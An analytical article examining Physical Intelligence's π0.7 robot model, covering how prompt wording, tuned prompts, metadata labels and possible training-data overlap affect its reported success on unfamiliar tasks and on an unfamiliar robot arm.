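Even a correct set of instructions can fail because of its wording. In the early air fryer experiment that Lucy Shi described to TechCrunch, about half an hour of rewording raised π0.7's success rate from 5% to 95%. According to BusinessGhana, Shi blamed the team for "not being good at prompt engineering", or writing instructions that a model responds to well.

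Shi has a point. As with coaching, the network was the same when it scored 5% as when it scored 95%, so the lower score badly understated what it could do at its best. But the low score also counts against the model, because a person would load an air fryer even if the request were clumsy. If π0.7 almost always fails under a wording that its own developers thought worth trying, it will probably fail often for customers, who don't know what phrases its training data contained and won't spend half an hour finding out.

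In the interview, Shi didn't give either wording or the number of attempts, or say whether the better wording helped with any other task. A success rate of exactly 5% requires at least 20 attempts. If the team made 20 with each wording, the robot succeeded once with the worse wording and 19 times with the better one, a difference far too large to be luck.

The team may also have changed more than the wording. In the company's published attempt, a single command was not enough for this task, so the explanation that reached 95% probably included step-by-step instructions. If the earlier explanation lacked them, part of the improvement came from adding those steps.

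### Why a tuned prompt flatters the score

Suppose a team tries several wordings on a task, keeps the best one and reports its score. If $s_i$ is the true success rate of wording $i$ and $\hat{s}_i$ the rate that the team measures, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat{s}_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i s_i$$

The wording that scores highest does so partly because it is better and partly by luck. If ten wordings all had a true success rate of 50% and the team tried each one ten times, the best measured score would average about 74%. Testing the chosen wording again with new attempts removes this overestimate.

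Luck of this kind can't explain a jump from 5% to 95%. A larger problem is that the prompt behind the 95% was fitted to one task, and perhaps to one kitchen. The attempt is still zero-shot in the company's sense, because nobody recorded arm movements, but someone watched the robot fail at this task and adjusted the prompt until it usually succeeded. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would do with another unfamiliar appliance, for which nobody has yet adjusted the prompt.

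Prompt tuning can also distort comparisons between models if a team refines its instructions on a new model and then gives the same instructions to older ones. Ai and colleagues don't explain how they chose the instructions for the coaching experiment, in which π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, so it is unclear whether prompt tuning affected the result.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, show a fairer way to measure the effect of wording. They tested π0 and π0.5 in simulation. For each task, a vision-language model generated three rounds of 16 rewordings and was given the scores from earlier rounds before each new one. For π0, they chose the best phrase on 18 arrangements of the objects, then retested it on all 24. The improvement was the same on the six arrangements not used to choose the phrase, so it was not an artefact of the selection.

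With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 percentage points worse on tasks whose object names weren't in its training data than on tasks whose object names were. With the best phrases, the gap shrank to 3 points. An apparent inability to do new tasks may therefore be partly a problem of phrasing, which supports Shi's view.

It is less clear how far good wording carries over to other tasks. Watts and Cui had a language model turn the scored phrases into 10 to 20 general rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". On 12 tasks that had not contributed to the rules, rewriting each instruction to follow them improved π0's success rate by a relative 16% to 27%. The starting rates were only 23% to 26%, so the gain was about four to six and a half percentage points.

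Searching for the best phrase for each task raised π0.5's success rate from 52% to 66% on tasks outside its fine-tuning data, while general phrasing rules gave no improvement. If π0.7 behaves the same way, users would have to spend the half hour that Shi described on each new task.

### What a single word can do

Outside researchers tested π0.7's predecessors and found that wording changes a person would hardly notice caused the largest differences in success.

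In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to put an apple in a pan. They kept the apple in the same position and changed only the instruction. The table lists some of their wordings alongside examples from the simulated tests.

| Test | Wording that worked | Wording that mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and Cui: π0.5, simulated stove | "switch on the stove": 100% | "switch on the hot plate": 2% |
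| Watts and Cui: π0.5, simulated stove | "fire up the stove": 100% | "turn on the stove": 6% |
| Watts and Cui: π0, simulated eggplant task | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge": 69% | The same without "purple": 8% |
| Chen and colleagues: π0.5, real arm | "apple on pan": 100% | "Onto the pan, place the apple": 0% |

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. π0.5 failed when Chen and colleagues told it to approach the apple from directly overhead and release it only over the centre of the pan. It also failed when they told it to "put the apple away", though that failure is more understandable because the instruction is vague. They don't state how many attempts they made with each wording, so the 0% and 100% results on the real arm may rest on very few.

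The simulated figures are more reliable, with 50 attempts per phrase for π0.5 and at least 72 for π0. However, Watts and Cui searched for large differences, and they estimate that chance alone would produce about 21 statistically significant differences among the 426 pairs of phrases they tested on π0.5. Chance could explain some of the smaller effects, but not a fall from 100% to 2%.

These patterns would be hard for a user to predict. Writing "pepsi" without the capital letter raised π0's success rate by 44 points. Adding "purple" to the eggplant raised it by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Its developers had trained this version of π0 on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording, but differences of this size remained.

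Watts and Cui also asked people aged 11 to 85 to watch videos of the 12 tasks and ask for each one as they would ask a child, an adult and a robot. π0 succeeded in 23% of attempts with their requests and 36% with the benchmark's standard instructions. The comparison is rough because each task had only one standard instruction, but it suggests that π0 succeeds substantially less often when people make requests in their own words.

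A reworded instruction can fail even when the model has recognised its meaning. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined three other robot models and ran one of them with an instruction and its paraphrase under identical conditions. Replacing a single internal signal shortly before the model produced its movements removed 96.8% of the difference between the two sets of movements and raised success from 60% to 96%. The information about the task had survived the paraphrase, but the part of the model that generates movements had not used it properly. If the same thing happens in π0.7, which also joins a language backbone to a separate action expert, then a failed prompt is as much the result of a flaw in the network as of a mistake by the person who wrote it.

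π0.7 may cope better than these results suggest. Watts and Cui found large differences less often in π0.5 than in the older π0. They also tested versions fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, which can tie a model to particular phrases. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of phrase pairs produced a large difference, compared with 5% on other tasks. Physical Intelligence ran π0.7 without fine-tuning it for individual tasks and trained it on more varied language. But the company has not published a test of π0.7 on many wordings of the same request.

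### When the words make no difference

A robot can also appear robust to rewording because its instructions have little effect on what it does. If a scene is always paired with the same action in the training data, the network can learn to choose that action from the picture alone.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of a simulated benchmark. Modest changes to some of them, such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position, cut success from 95% to below 30%, while changes to the instruction had surprisingly little effect. Further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction completely. According to Watts and Cui, another 2025 study, *LIBERO-PRO*, found that neither paraphrasing the instruction nor replacing it with nonsense reduced success.

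In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model without π0.5's pretraining on web data. They trained both on 28 simulated tasks and ran 200 attempts at each task under each condition. Paraphrasing the instruction, removing it, or replacing it with random words barely affected ACT, so ACT probably did not use the instruction.

π0.5 did use it, and suffered for it. On the tasks for two arms, its success rate fell by these proportions:

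- 64% with a paraphrase
- 72% with no instruction
- 88% with the instruction for a different task
- 91% with random English words

Giving a sentence with the right meaning hurt performance nearly as much as giving no sentence. π0.5 completed only about 13% of attempts at these tasks to begin with, so the proportional losses are from a low base.

Some models fall between these extremes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences reduced the success of four robot models in two simulated benchmarks. Replacing a noun usually did less damage on one of the benchmarks, though how much less varied with the task. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success with paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across models not adapted to the paraphrases. The models' ranking also depended on how the test altered the language, so a single score for robustness to wording can mislead.

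A useful test should therefore check that the robot behaves the same way when a request is reworded and changes its behavior when asked for something different. Physical Intelligence tested the response to different requests directly, by asking π0.7 to do the opposite of the behavior in its training data.

### Instructions that contradict the training data

In the training data for clearing tables, robots put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin for dirty tableware. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to do the reverse with seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of trash. It earned one point for each object it put in the requested bin. A robot that repeated the pattern in its data would score zero, so this is a clean test of whether the words controlled π0.7's behavior.

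The other task was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what the training data showed. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks, though the paper shows the gap only in a bar chart without printed values.

Ai and colleagues describe subgoal images as critical for success in moving food from the microwave to the fridge. The instruction alone did not reliably overcome π0.7's habit. The world model could generate an image of the food in the fridge because it had learned from many web images and edits, in which plates are not specifically associated with microwaves. Given that image, π0.7 had to find the movements that lead from the current scene to the one shown, and it no longer had to rely on the instruction for where the plate should go.

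Scores on this task are harder to interpret than those on the sorting task. The robot gets four of the six points for opening and closing the two doors, one for taking the plate out of the microwave and one for putting it in the fridge. It could therefore score 67% progress without touching the plate. The paper gives no separate success rate, so readers can't tell from its chart how often the plate reached the fridge.

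#### Unusual descriptions

The team also tested whether π0.7 could identify objects from indirect descriptions. In tests on an office desk, the standard instructions used plain phrases similar to those in the training data, such as "pick up the spoon". The complex ones required some inference to identify the target, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" or the fruit on the largest plate.

All three generations of the model succeeded with the standard instructions. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors with the complex ones, and subgoal images improved its performance further. Here too, some of the understanding seems to have come from the world model, which generated an image of the right object in the gripper that π0.7 could follow.

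This is encouraging evidence about meaning, but it doesn't settle the question that Shi's story raises. Asking for the spoon and asking for the object for eating soup come close to a paraphrase test, since both phrases can refer to the same thing. But Ai and colleagues report only the combined success rate for each group of instructions, not the difference between phrases with the same goal. π0.5 also succeeded with the plain instructions in this test, but it failed when other researchers changed "stove" to "hot plate".

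Subgoal images made little difference to short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, but improved shirt folding on an unfamiliar robot. Their largest reported effect was on the microwave task, where the instruction conflicted with the training data. Using these images also makes π0.7 depend on a second model, the world model, to generate them correctly from the instruction. If the world model generated an image with the wrong object, the robot would have a detailed picture of the wrong goal. The paper doesn't report how often that happened.

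### What the speed and quality labels contribute

Performance also depends on parts of the prompt that no user would think to write. Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without episode metadata (labels for speed, quality and mistakes) and compared it with the full model on four familiar tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building a box.

The full model did better on all four. The gap was clearest in throughput, the number of successes per hour, which falls when a robot fails more often or works more slowly. This fits the labels' purpose of separating good recordings from poor ones.

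Another version kept the labels but left out recordings of earlier models doing the tasks, and it also did worse than the full model. The recordings included many poor attempts, as well as attempts by specialist models that the company had trained to do these jobs well. π0.7 could not match the specialists without those recordings, and it needed the labels to learn from the recordings selectively.

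Some of the advantage may come from the way the team used the labels at run time. For tasks that require dexterity, it exaggerated their influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network refines each chunk of movement in the direction

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \log \pi_{\theta}(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o},\mathcal{C}) + \beta\left[\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \log \pi_{\theta}(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o},\mathcal{C}) - \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \log \pi_{\theta}(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o},\mathcal{C}^{\text{uncond}})\right]$$

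where $\mathcal{C}$ is the full prompt and $\mathcal{C}^{\text{uncond}}$ is the same prompt without the labels. The expression in brackets is the difference that the labels make. With $\beta = 0$, they have their ordinary effect, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the movements further towards "fast, good and without mistakes". The team used values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. A model trained without labels can't use this technique on them, so the comparison may combine the benefit of labeled training data with that of guidance. And if the team picked $\beta$ after watching the robot do the same job, the scores carry some of the bias that comes from tuning a prompt on the test task.

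#### When more data makes a robot worse

In a second experiment, Ai and colleagues varied the quality of the training data. They sorted their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by the speed and quality of the folding, then made four collections containing the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the recordings. They trained two models from scratch on each collection, one with metadata and one without.

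The models with metadata kept improving as the collection grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without metadata, adding the poorer recordings could make a model worse. The Decoder cites this result as a sign of how much metadata matters when a company wants to train on ever more data.

The experiment is well designed, because both models in each pair learned from the same recordings and the labels are the only intended difference between them. But it covers only one familiar laundry task. It shows that labels let the network benefit from mediocre recordings of a task it was trained on, and doesn't test how much they help with a task for which it has no recordings.

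It also tests the effect of labels during training, not how sensitive the finished model is to them. The team left labels out at random during training, and at its stated rates about 27% of the examples lacked at least one of the three. The finished model should therefore tolerate a missing label. Ai and colleagues report no test of how it behaves with a wrong label, such as a speed that is far too fast for an unfamiliar appliance.

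## Whether the "unseen" tasks were really new

An appliance is unfamiliar only if the training data contain nothing like it, and Physical Intelligence can't be sure of that. In the paper's discussion section, Ai and colleagues write that with such a large and varied dataset, it is practically difficult to determine which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen". They did not deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but related skills may be in the dataset under a different label, or a robot may have performed them while doing another job.

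The test of moving food from the microwave to the fridge is a likely example, judging by the paper's own diagrams. One diagram breaks down a task called "put food on table", in which the robot opens a microwave and picks up the plate of food inside. Another shows a demonstration of putting ketchup in the fridge. If the first diagram also comes from training data, the network had already learned both halves of the new task from other tasks.

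Ai and colleagues removed the most direct source of overlap between the tests and the training data. They train on runs from tests of older models, so π0.7 could have learned from π0.6's attempts at the tasks in its own evaluation. To prevent this, they did not train on autonomous runs from any test that focuses on generalization, including the ones in the paper. The demonstrations, videos of people and outside datasets used for training could still show similar tasks.

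### The air fryer recordings

The company describes searching for the origins of only one new skill, using the air fryer. In the announcement, Ai and colleagues report that after a lot of searching they found two episodes (recorded attempts) from a home, plus material from DROID, an open-source collection of recordings of a Franka robot arm. One home episode has a label about pushing the basket into the air fryer. The other is labeled "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter", which sounds like moving the basket, though the company describes both episodes as closing an air fryer.

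TechCrunch counted only two relevant episodes in the entire dataset, according to its article as reproduced by BusinessGhana. In one, a robot pushes an air fryer closed. In the other, from an open-source dataset, a robot puts a plastic bottle inside an air fryer on someone's instructions. The company lists at least three episodes, two from the home and at least one from DROID. TechCrunch probably left out one of the home episodes.

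The Decoder looked at the DROID video, which shows the Franka arm opening the air fryer's drawer and placing the bottle inside, and considers this very similar in structure to the sweet potato task. But Ai and colleagues say the episodes look "quite different" from what the mobile robot does in their experiments, and they take the difference as a sign that π0.7 composed the behavior.

| Feature | Home episodes | DROID video | Air fryer test |
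|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Type unspecified | One Franka arm | A mobile robot with two arms |
| Object that goes in | None | A plastic bottle | A sweet potato |
| Action | Pushing the basket in; apparently moving it | Opening the drawer, putting the object inside | Opening, picking up, putting inside, closing |
| Order of steps | A single step in each label | Open, then insert | Open, pick up, insert, close |
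| Camera view | No written description | No written description | Front, rear and one on each wrist |

The Decoder is right about the actions and their order. The DROID video shows the opening and the placing, and presumably the picking up, unless the bottle was in the gripper from the start. The home episodes show the closing. Together, the recordings contain every step that earns a point, with a bottle in place of the potato, but judging by the written descriptions, no single recording contains the whole sequence.

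The company's best reason for saying "quite different" is that the robot was different. Replaying a Franka's joint movements on an arm of another shape would not load the air fryer. But the company's other main claim is that π0.7 transfers skills between robots, which weakens this defence. If the model can fold T-shirts on a heavy UR5e after training on recordings of small, light arms, it can presumably also learn something about air fryers from a Franka. That would still be generalization, but from one robot to another, and the company presents the air fryer as evidence that the model combines skills.

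However, a single video of a different robot with a different object is very unlikely to have taught π0.7 the task by itself. By comparison, *VLA-Pro* (2026), a method for transferring skills to new tasks, used 50 recorded demonstrations of each task its real robot trained on.

The training data may contain other relevant recordings. Ai and colleagues don't explain how they searched, and a search by label would miss skills recorded under another name, which are the cases they warn about. They also write that similar appliances appear in other contexts in human data and external datasets, but the clips they published all show robots. Relevant knowledge could also have come through the world model, which the team trained partly on videos that people filmed from their own point of view. Its subgoal images guided some of the coached air fryer runs. Lucy Shi told TechCrunch that it is very hard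 to track down where π0.7's knowledge comes from, or where it will succeed or fail.

### The company's defence of "remixing"

The Decoder connects the air fryer dispute to a long-running debate about data contamination in language models, which occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training text. A high score may then reflect recall of the answers rather than an ability to handle new questions.

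The comparison with robots is useful but imperfect. Developers of a language model can search its training text for the wording of a test question. A robot recording has no wording apart from its label, and no two attempts look exactly alike, so how closely a recording matches a test is a matter of degree. Memorisation also helps a robot less, because a language model can repeat a memorised answer word for word, while a robot still has to adjust its reach to the particular potato and its position.

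Ai and colleagues raise the comparison with language models themselves and answer it with an argument that has three premises:

1. π0.7 may be generalizing mainly by "remixing" skills and behaviors from other situations.
2. Remixing of this kind is the essence of compositional generalization.
3. The practical consequences are similar whether a behavior is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, because in both cases a user can prompt the robot and doesn't have to collect data for the task.

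If all three hold, it matters little which tasks were strictly unseen.

The second premise is sound, and it is a stronger claim than it may seem, because robots that know the parts of a task often can't combine them. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four robot models on 50 short simulated tasks and tested them on 19 pairs of tasks that the models had never done in sequence. Each model made 380 attempts. The researchers gave the models the correct instruction for each step and switched to the next at the right moment, much as a coach does. Even with this help, the best model completed both steps in order in only 19.7% of attempts, and π0.5 did so in 1.6%.

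Failures clustered at the switch from one skill to the next. Each skill had started from a standard position in training, but in the test the second skill had to start wherever the first had left the arm and the objects. The same skill could work after one skill and fail after another.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot experiment. The robot was told to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book. The training data included placing a bookmark on a book and placing a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never a pen on a book. A version of π0.5 trained further on the benchmark's tasks failed all ten attempts. Its average score was 0.40, and the first placement was worth 0.5, so it must have placed the bookmark correctly in eight of them. It then stopped, while in other attempts it went straight for the pen. A general-purpose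 AI agent that controlled the robot directly completed all ten attempts, so the task was feasible.

Against this background, a model that reliably remixed familiar skills would be a real advance, even if every skill came from its training data.

The Decoder disputes the assumption, implied by the word "remixing", that the parts came from separate situations. If one recording showed a robot opening an air fryer and putting something in it, then the training data already combined most of the parts. The argument would still be sound as a general account of composition, but it would not apply to the company's favorite example.

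The third premise covers every new task a user might want, so whether it is true depends on how widely the ability generalizes. It is true for someone who owns an air fryer like the one in the test and only wants it loaded. But a buyer with a waffle iron needs to know whether success with the air fryer came from general skill or from a few lucky recordings, because only general skill would carry over. The company has also not yet done away with data collection. In the workflow described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model on it.

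### How new does a combination have to be?

Part of the disagreement comes from the loose use of "unseen" in robotics. The test tasks in *VLA-Pro* share objects or actions with the training tasks but are not identical to any of them. By that convention, the sweet potato task is unseen even with the DROID video in the data. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), which tested π0.5 and reported success in 24% of attempts across all unseen tasks, divides those tasks into ones that resemble something in training and ones with no similar objects or motions. Loading an air fryer would belong in the first group.

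*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for compositional generalization, requiring "skill sequences or handoffs absent from the demonstrations". A handoff is the point where one skill ends and the next begins. Moving an object to a new position doesn't count, because the robot still performs the same skills in the same order. Replacing a bottle with a potato presumably wouldn't count either.

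By this standard the air fryer task is a new combination, but only barely. According to The Decoder, the DROID video ends with the bottle inside the air fryer, so going from inserting an object to closing the air fryer could be new. Switching between arms could also be new, because the coached robot opened the air fryer with its left arm and fetched the potato with its right, which a single Franka arm can't do.

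Moving food from the microwave to the fridge was more clearly a new task. The company had recorded the whole job only in reverse, so the robot had to combine familiar steps in a new order. This makes it better evidence of composition than the air fryer task, which received far more attention. However, π0.7 depended on subgoal images for this task, which weakens the evidence because part of the recombining happened in the world model.

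Jiang and colleagues also separate two abilities that the phrase "combining skills" runs together. Something has to choose the sequence of skills, and each skill has to work from the situation in which the previous one leaves the robot. They write the second condition as

$$o_{t_j} \in W(\pi_{i_j}) \quad \text{for every step } j$$

where $o_{t_j}$ is what the robot observes when step $j$ begins, $\pi_{i_j}$ is the skill it uses for that step, and $W$ is the set of starting situations from which the skill reliably succeeds. In the coached air fryer runs, a person chose the sequence. What π0.7 contributed was the second ability, to carry out each step from an unusual starting point. In the unguided attempt it needed both, and it did not finish.

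Jiang and colleagues can apply their definition strictly because they work with small datasets. Their robot learned each long task from twelve demonstrations, so anyone can list the sequences and handoffs it had met, and it solved 8 of 16 combinations that were not on the list. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) has an equally transparent design. A real robot had four colored cubes and four plates in the same colors. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations for each of the four matching pairs, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, which left 12 pairs without any. Nobody needs to search for a hidden recording of the blue cube on the green plate. (Jiang and colleagues would probably not call this a new composition, because picking up and then placing is the same sequence throughout.)

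Physical Intelligence can't list its data in this way, but some of its tests avoid the problem. Ai and colleagues say it is also hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is, so they wrote unusual ones. Success at the reversed table-clearing task, in particular, is hard to explain as recall.

### An appliance with no close match

Testing π0.7 on an appliance unlike any in its training data can distinguish between the two explanations of the air fryer result. A waffle iron would work as a test if the data included robots lifting lids, gripping handles and putting food into containers, but no waffle iron or anything much like one.

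If π0.7 mainly combines skills, it should do about as well with the waffle iron under coaching as it did with the air fryer, because each movement is familiar. If it mainly relies on close matches, it should do much worse, and it might pull at the lid as if it were a drawer because the most similar appliance in its data opens that way. Failure on a movement that is itself new, such as an unusual twisting lock, would not help distinguish these explanations, since neither gives reason to expect success there. The test therefore has to use familiar movements in an unfamiliar combination.

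Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different model. They took a robot model that had learned single skills, trained it further on a limited set of complete sequences, and tested it on three groups of combinations.

| Combinations in the test | Attempts with all steps completed in order |
|---|---|
| Included in the training sequences | 40.0% |
| Partly overlapping with them | 15.0% |
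| No overlap | 4.4% |

The steep fall is to be expected from a model that relies on close matches, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model had memorised templates of sequences. π0.7 may behave differently, since it learned from far more varied data. But Ai and colleagues have not published a comparable analysis that sorts new tasks by their distance from the nearest recording. They report a search for related episodes only for the air fryer, so readers can't tell whether the data held more closely related episodes for the toaster oven, the rice cooker or the French press, or none at all.

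A more direct test would be to delete the known air fryer episodes, retrain the model and coach it through the task again. If it did just as well, those episodes were not necessary for its performance. This would be expensive, but the company has already retrained π0.7 for a different purpose with a fifth of its data removed.

The closest thing to a spontaneous test is an anecdote from Ashwin Balakrishna, a research scientist at the company, who told TechCrunch that he bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to rotate a gear, which "just worked". Balakrishna added that knowing what was in the data had usually made it possible to guess what a model could do, and that the first real surprises had come in the last few months. Levine compared the feeling to reading an early language model's story about unicorns in the Andes and wondering where it had learned about them.

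Surprise of this kind is some evidence of generalization, because these people know the data well. But surprise is also likely once a dataset has grown too large for anyone to know completely. The company had to search extensively to find about three recordings of air fryers. If the data included a forgotten recording of a robot turning something like a gear, the robot's success would have been just as surprising. Rotating a gear is also a single motion, so it is little evidence that the model can combine several.

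### Training without the most varied data

The paper reports only one controlled experiment on where the model's ability to do new tasks comes from. It compared the full model with a version trained without the most varied 20% of the data and another trained without a random 20%. The version without the most varied data did worst on every short new task in the comparison.

The random removal is a good control for quantity, so the gap between the two reduced versions has to come from which recordings were missing. This supports the company's view that variety matters for new tasks. How much it matters is less certain, because the chart has no printed values and Ai and colleagues don't explain how they ranked recordings by variety. They also caution that datasets of this size are very difficult to divide cleanly enough to isolate variety.

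The experiment does not show whether the model was recombining movements or recalling close matches, because both explanations fit the result. The most varied fifth of the data supplies many different movements that a model could combine, but it is also the part most likely to include a stray recording of someone using a French press. Removing it takes away both the movements and any close matches.

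The random removal doesn't correct for this. Suppose that a new task has $m$ close matches in the data, and that each recording has an independent 20% chance of removal. The chance that the model loses all of them is

$$P(\text{all removed}) = 0.2^{\,m}$$

The chance of losing every close match is 20% for a task with one, 4% for a task with two and 0.8% for a task with three. The version with data removed at random would therefore usually keep at least one close match for each task, while the version without the most varied data could lose them all. A model that depended entirely on recall could produce the same difference between the bars.

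To tell recall from recombination, the team would have to remove the recordings most similar to the test tasks and keep the rest of the varied data. The larger the resulting drop in performance, the stronger the evidence for recall. The experiment they ran also doesn't account for the DROID video. They describe the missing recordings as their own robot data, which suggests that outside datasets stayed in all three versions.

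Levine made the stronger claim to TechCrunch that once a model starts remixing what it has learned, its capabilities grow more than linearly with the amount of data. Testing that would require training a series of models on increasing amounts of data and scoring them on the same new tasks. The paper varies the amount of data this way only for folding T-shirts and shorts, a task the model had already learned from recordings.

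## How much performance fell on unseen tasks and unfamiliar robots

π0.7 fails more often at new tasks than at familiar ones. According to the paper's discussion section, its success rates are often above 90% on seen tasks, but 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of a task with a robot. At a 90% success rate, a household robot doing five jobs a day would fail on average once every two days. At 60% to 80%, it would fail once or twice a day.

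The team doesn't list the tests behind the 60% to 80% range. The paper gives success rates for the four short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, and for folding T-shirts on the UR5e (80%). It gives only task progress for the coached kitchen tasks and the other five tests of transfer between robots, so readers can't check whether success rates on those fall within the range. The range can't include long new tasks given as a single command, since the team writes that these would not work.

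The gap between the two figures may understate how much unfamiliarity lowers performance. The familiar tasks include making espresso and building a box, while several of the new ones consist of a single motion. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at a hard familiar task and 70% of the time at an easy new one, unfamiliarity has lowered its success rate by more than 20 points. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only whether the training data covered it. T-shirt folding comes closest to this, but the paper's test of familiar laundry starts with a garment in a basket and ends with it on a pile, while the UR5e test starts with a shirt flat on the table and is scored differently.

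### Why a different arm is a hard problem

π0.7's training data included other tasks on the UR5e, such as putting a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic food containers, but no laundry. Ai and colleagues describe the UR5e as one of the least represented robots in the training set. To fold a shirt with it, the model had to combine what it had learned about folding from small, light arms with what it had learned about moving a UR5e from other tasks.

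In these tests the network set the angles of the robot's joints, and the same angles put the gripper in different places on different arms. For a simplified flat arm with two segments of lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the gripper's forward distance from the base is

$$x = \ell_1\cos\theta_1 + \ell_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the joint angles. If both segments are twice as long, the same angles carry the gripper twice as far. The UR5e's arms are significantly longer than those of the small robot, so copying the recorded angles would miss the shirt. π0.7's prompt contains no description of the arm either, and the network has to recognise which robot it is controlling from the camera images and joint positions.

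Heavy arms are harder to move precisely because they take longer to speed up and stop. A simple controller turns the network's output into motion by pushing each joint harder the further it is from its target. Ai and colleagues found the UR5e hard to operate by remote control because of its weight and its relatively imprecise grippers. The UR5e also runs at 20 steps a second instead of 50, so the network corrects its movements only about once a second.

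The UR5e arms also stand at the sides of the table, while the small robot's arms stand at one edge, so different grips are practical. Human operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper and pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.5 and π0.6 transferred better to a new arm when the network gave the position of the gripper and conventional software calculated the joint angles. It found no substantial difference across six transfer tasks. Converting movements from one arm's geometry to another's was therefore probably not the main obstacle for those models. The models also needed a way of doing the task that suited the new arm. The team did not report the same comparison for π0.7.

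### From table setting to folded shirts

The paper's transfer tests ranged from one where all three generations of the model did well to one where π0.7 clearly led.

| Task and maximum points | Robots that supplied the data | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table (7) | Several mobile, static and single-arm robots | Small two-armed robot | All three models did well |
| Put a pouch in a backpack (3) | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
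| Nest food containers and stack their lids (6) | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Put two shirts in a grocery bag (4) | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Fold a towel (none listed) | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |
| Fold a T-shirt (6) | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

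Table setting was the easiest case because the model could learn what the task has in common across several robots. Some of those robots may also have been much like the test robot, since the company has a single-arm system that uses the same arms as the small two-armed robot.

π0.5 fell away as soon as all the data came from one larger, heavier robot. π0.6 still did well there, so a good part of the ability to transfer skills between robots predates π0.7. The newest model's advantage is clearest in the move from small arms to the UR5e, where the robot needed a different strategy.

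These tests don't show which difference between the robots lowered performance the most, because the task changes along with the robot from one row of the table to the next, and sometimes the number of arms changes too. The chart also has no printed values, and it reports only progress, which includes partial credit. A robot earns half the points for bagging shirts if it picks up both shirts but gets neither into the bag. In the backpack task, it earns two of three points for picking up the pouch and grasping the backpack.

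The team presents the bagging task as evidence that π0.7 can find strategies missing from the source data. On the small robot, operators used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt. The UR5e has only one arm, so π0.7 couldn't have copied this method in full. Instead, it dropped the shirt in from above, which the UR5e is tall enough to do. But the UR5e recordings of other tasks may well include gripping objects from above and lowering them into containers. If so, π0.7 was applying a strategy already in its UR5e data to a new object.

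Subgoal images help here because they show the robot that is doing the task. According to the team, the world model generates an image of a plausible UR5e grip by visual analogy with the other robot, and the network can then follow that image.

### Transfer in other developers' tests

Other groups also report large losses when a task moves to another robot. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, describes a similar test. The training data covered two related arms, Piper and Piper-X, but included five tasks that were demonstrated only on Piper. The model averaged 63% progress on those tasks when it controlled Piper-X. Unlike π0.7, this model receives an explicit description of the robot's joints and geometry, so that information alone doesn't remove the difficulty.

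A robot entirely absent from the training data is a harder case. Lin and colleagues trained their model without data from the Unitree G1, a humanoid, then adapted it using a limited set of demonstrations on that robot. The adapted model averaged 70% progress on three tasks, while π0.5 reached 11%. The π0.7 paper has no comparable test on a robot absent from its model's training data.

*SkelWAM* (2026) reports that its model, built for zero-shot transfer, succeeded in 43% of 1,000 attempts on ten target robots. On the UR5e it succeeded 13% of the time, and the best competing method 15%. Success also varied widely by type of task, with 61% on the Cross-Object subset and 18% on Cross-Long. π0.7's 80% on the UR5e is much higher, but the tasks differ and π0.7 had the benefit of UR5e recordings of other jobs.

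### Ten operators fold the same shirt

To judge whether 80% is good for this robot, the team had people attempt the same job by remote control. It recruited ten operators from its most experienced 2%, who averaged 375 hours across all robots. They had collected the shirt-folding data on the original robot, according to Ai and colleagues, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e.

Each operator made three attempts, for 30 in total, with no practice beforehand. The shirt started flat on the table. The operators and the model had the same time limit and scoring rules, and the team told the operators to aim for success.

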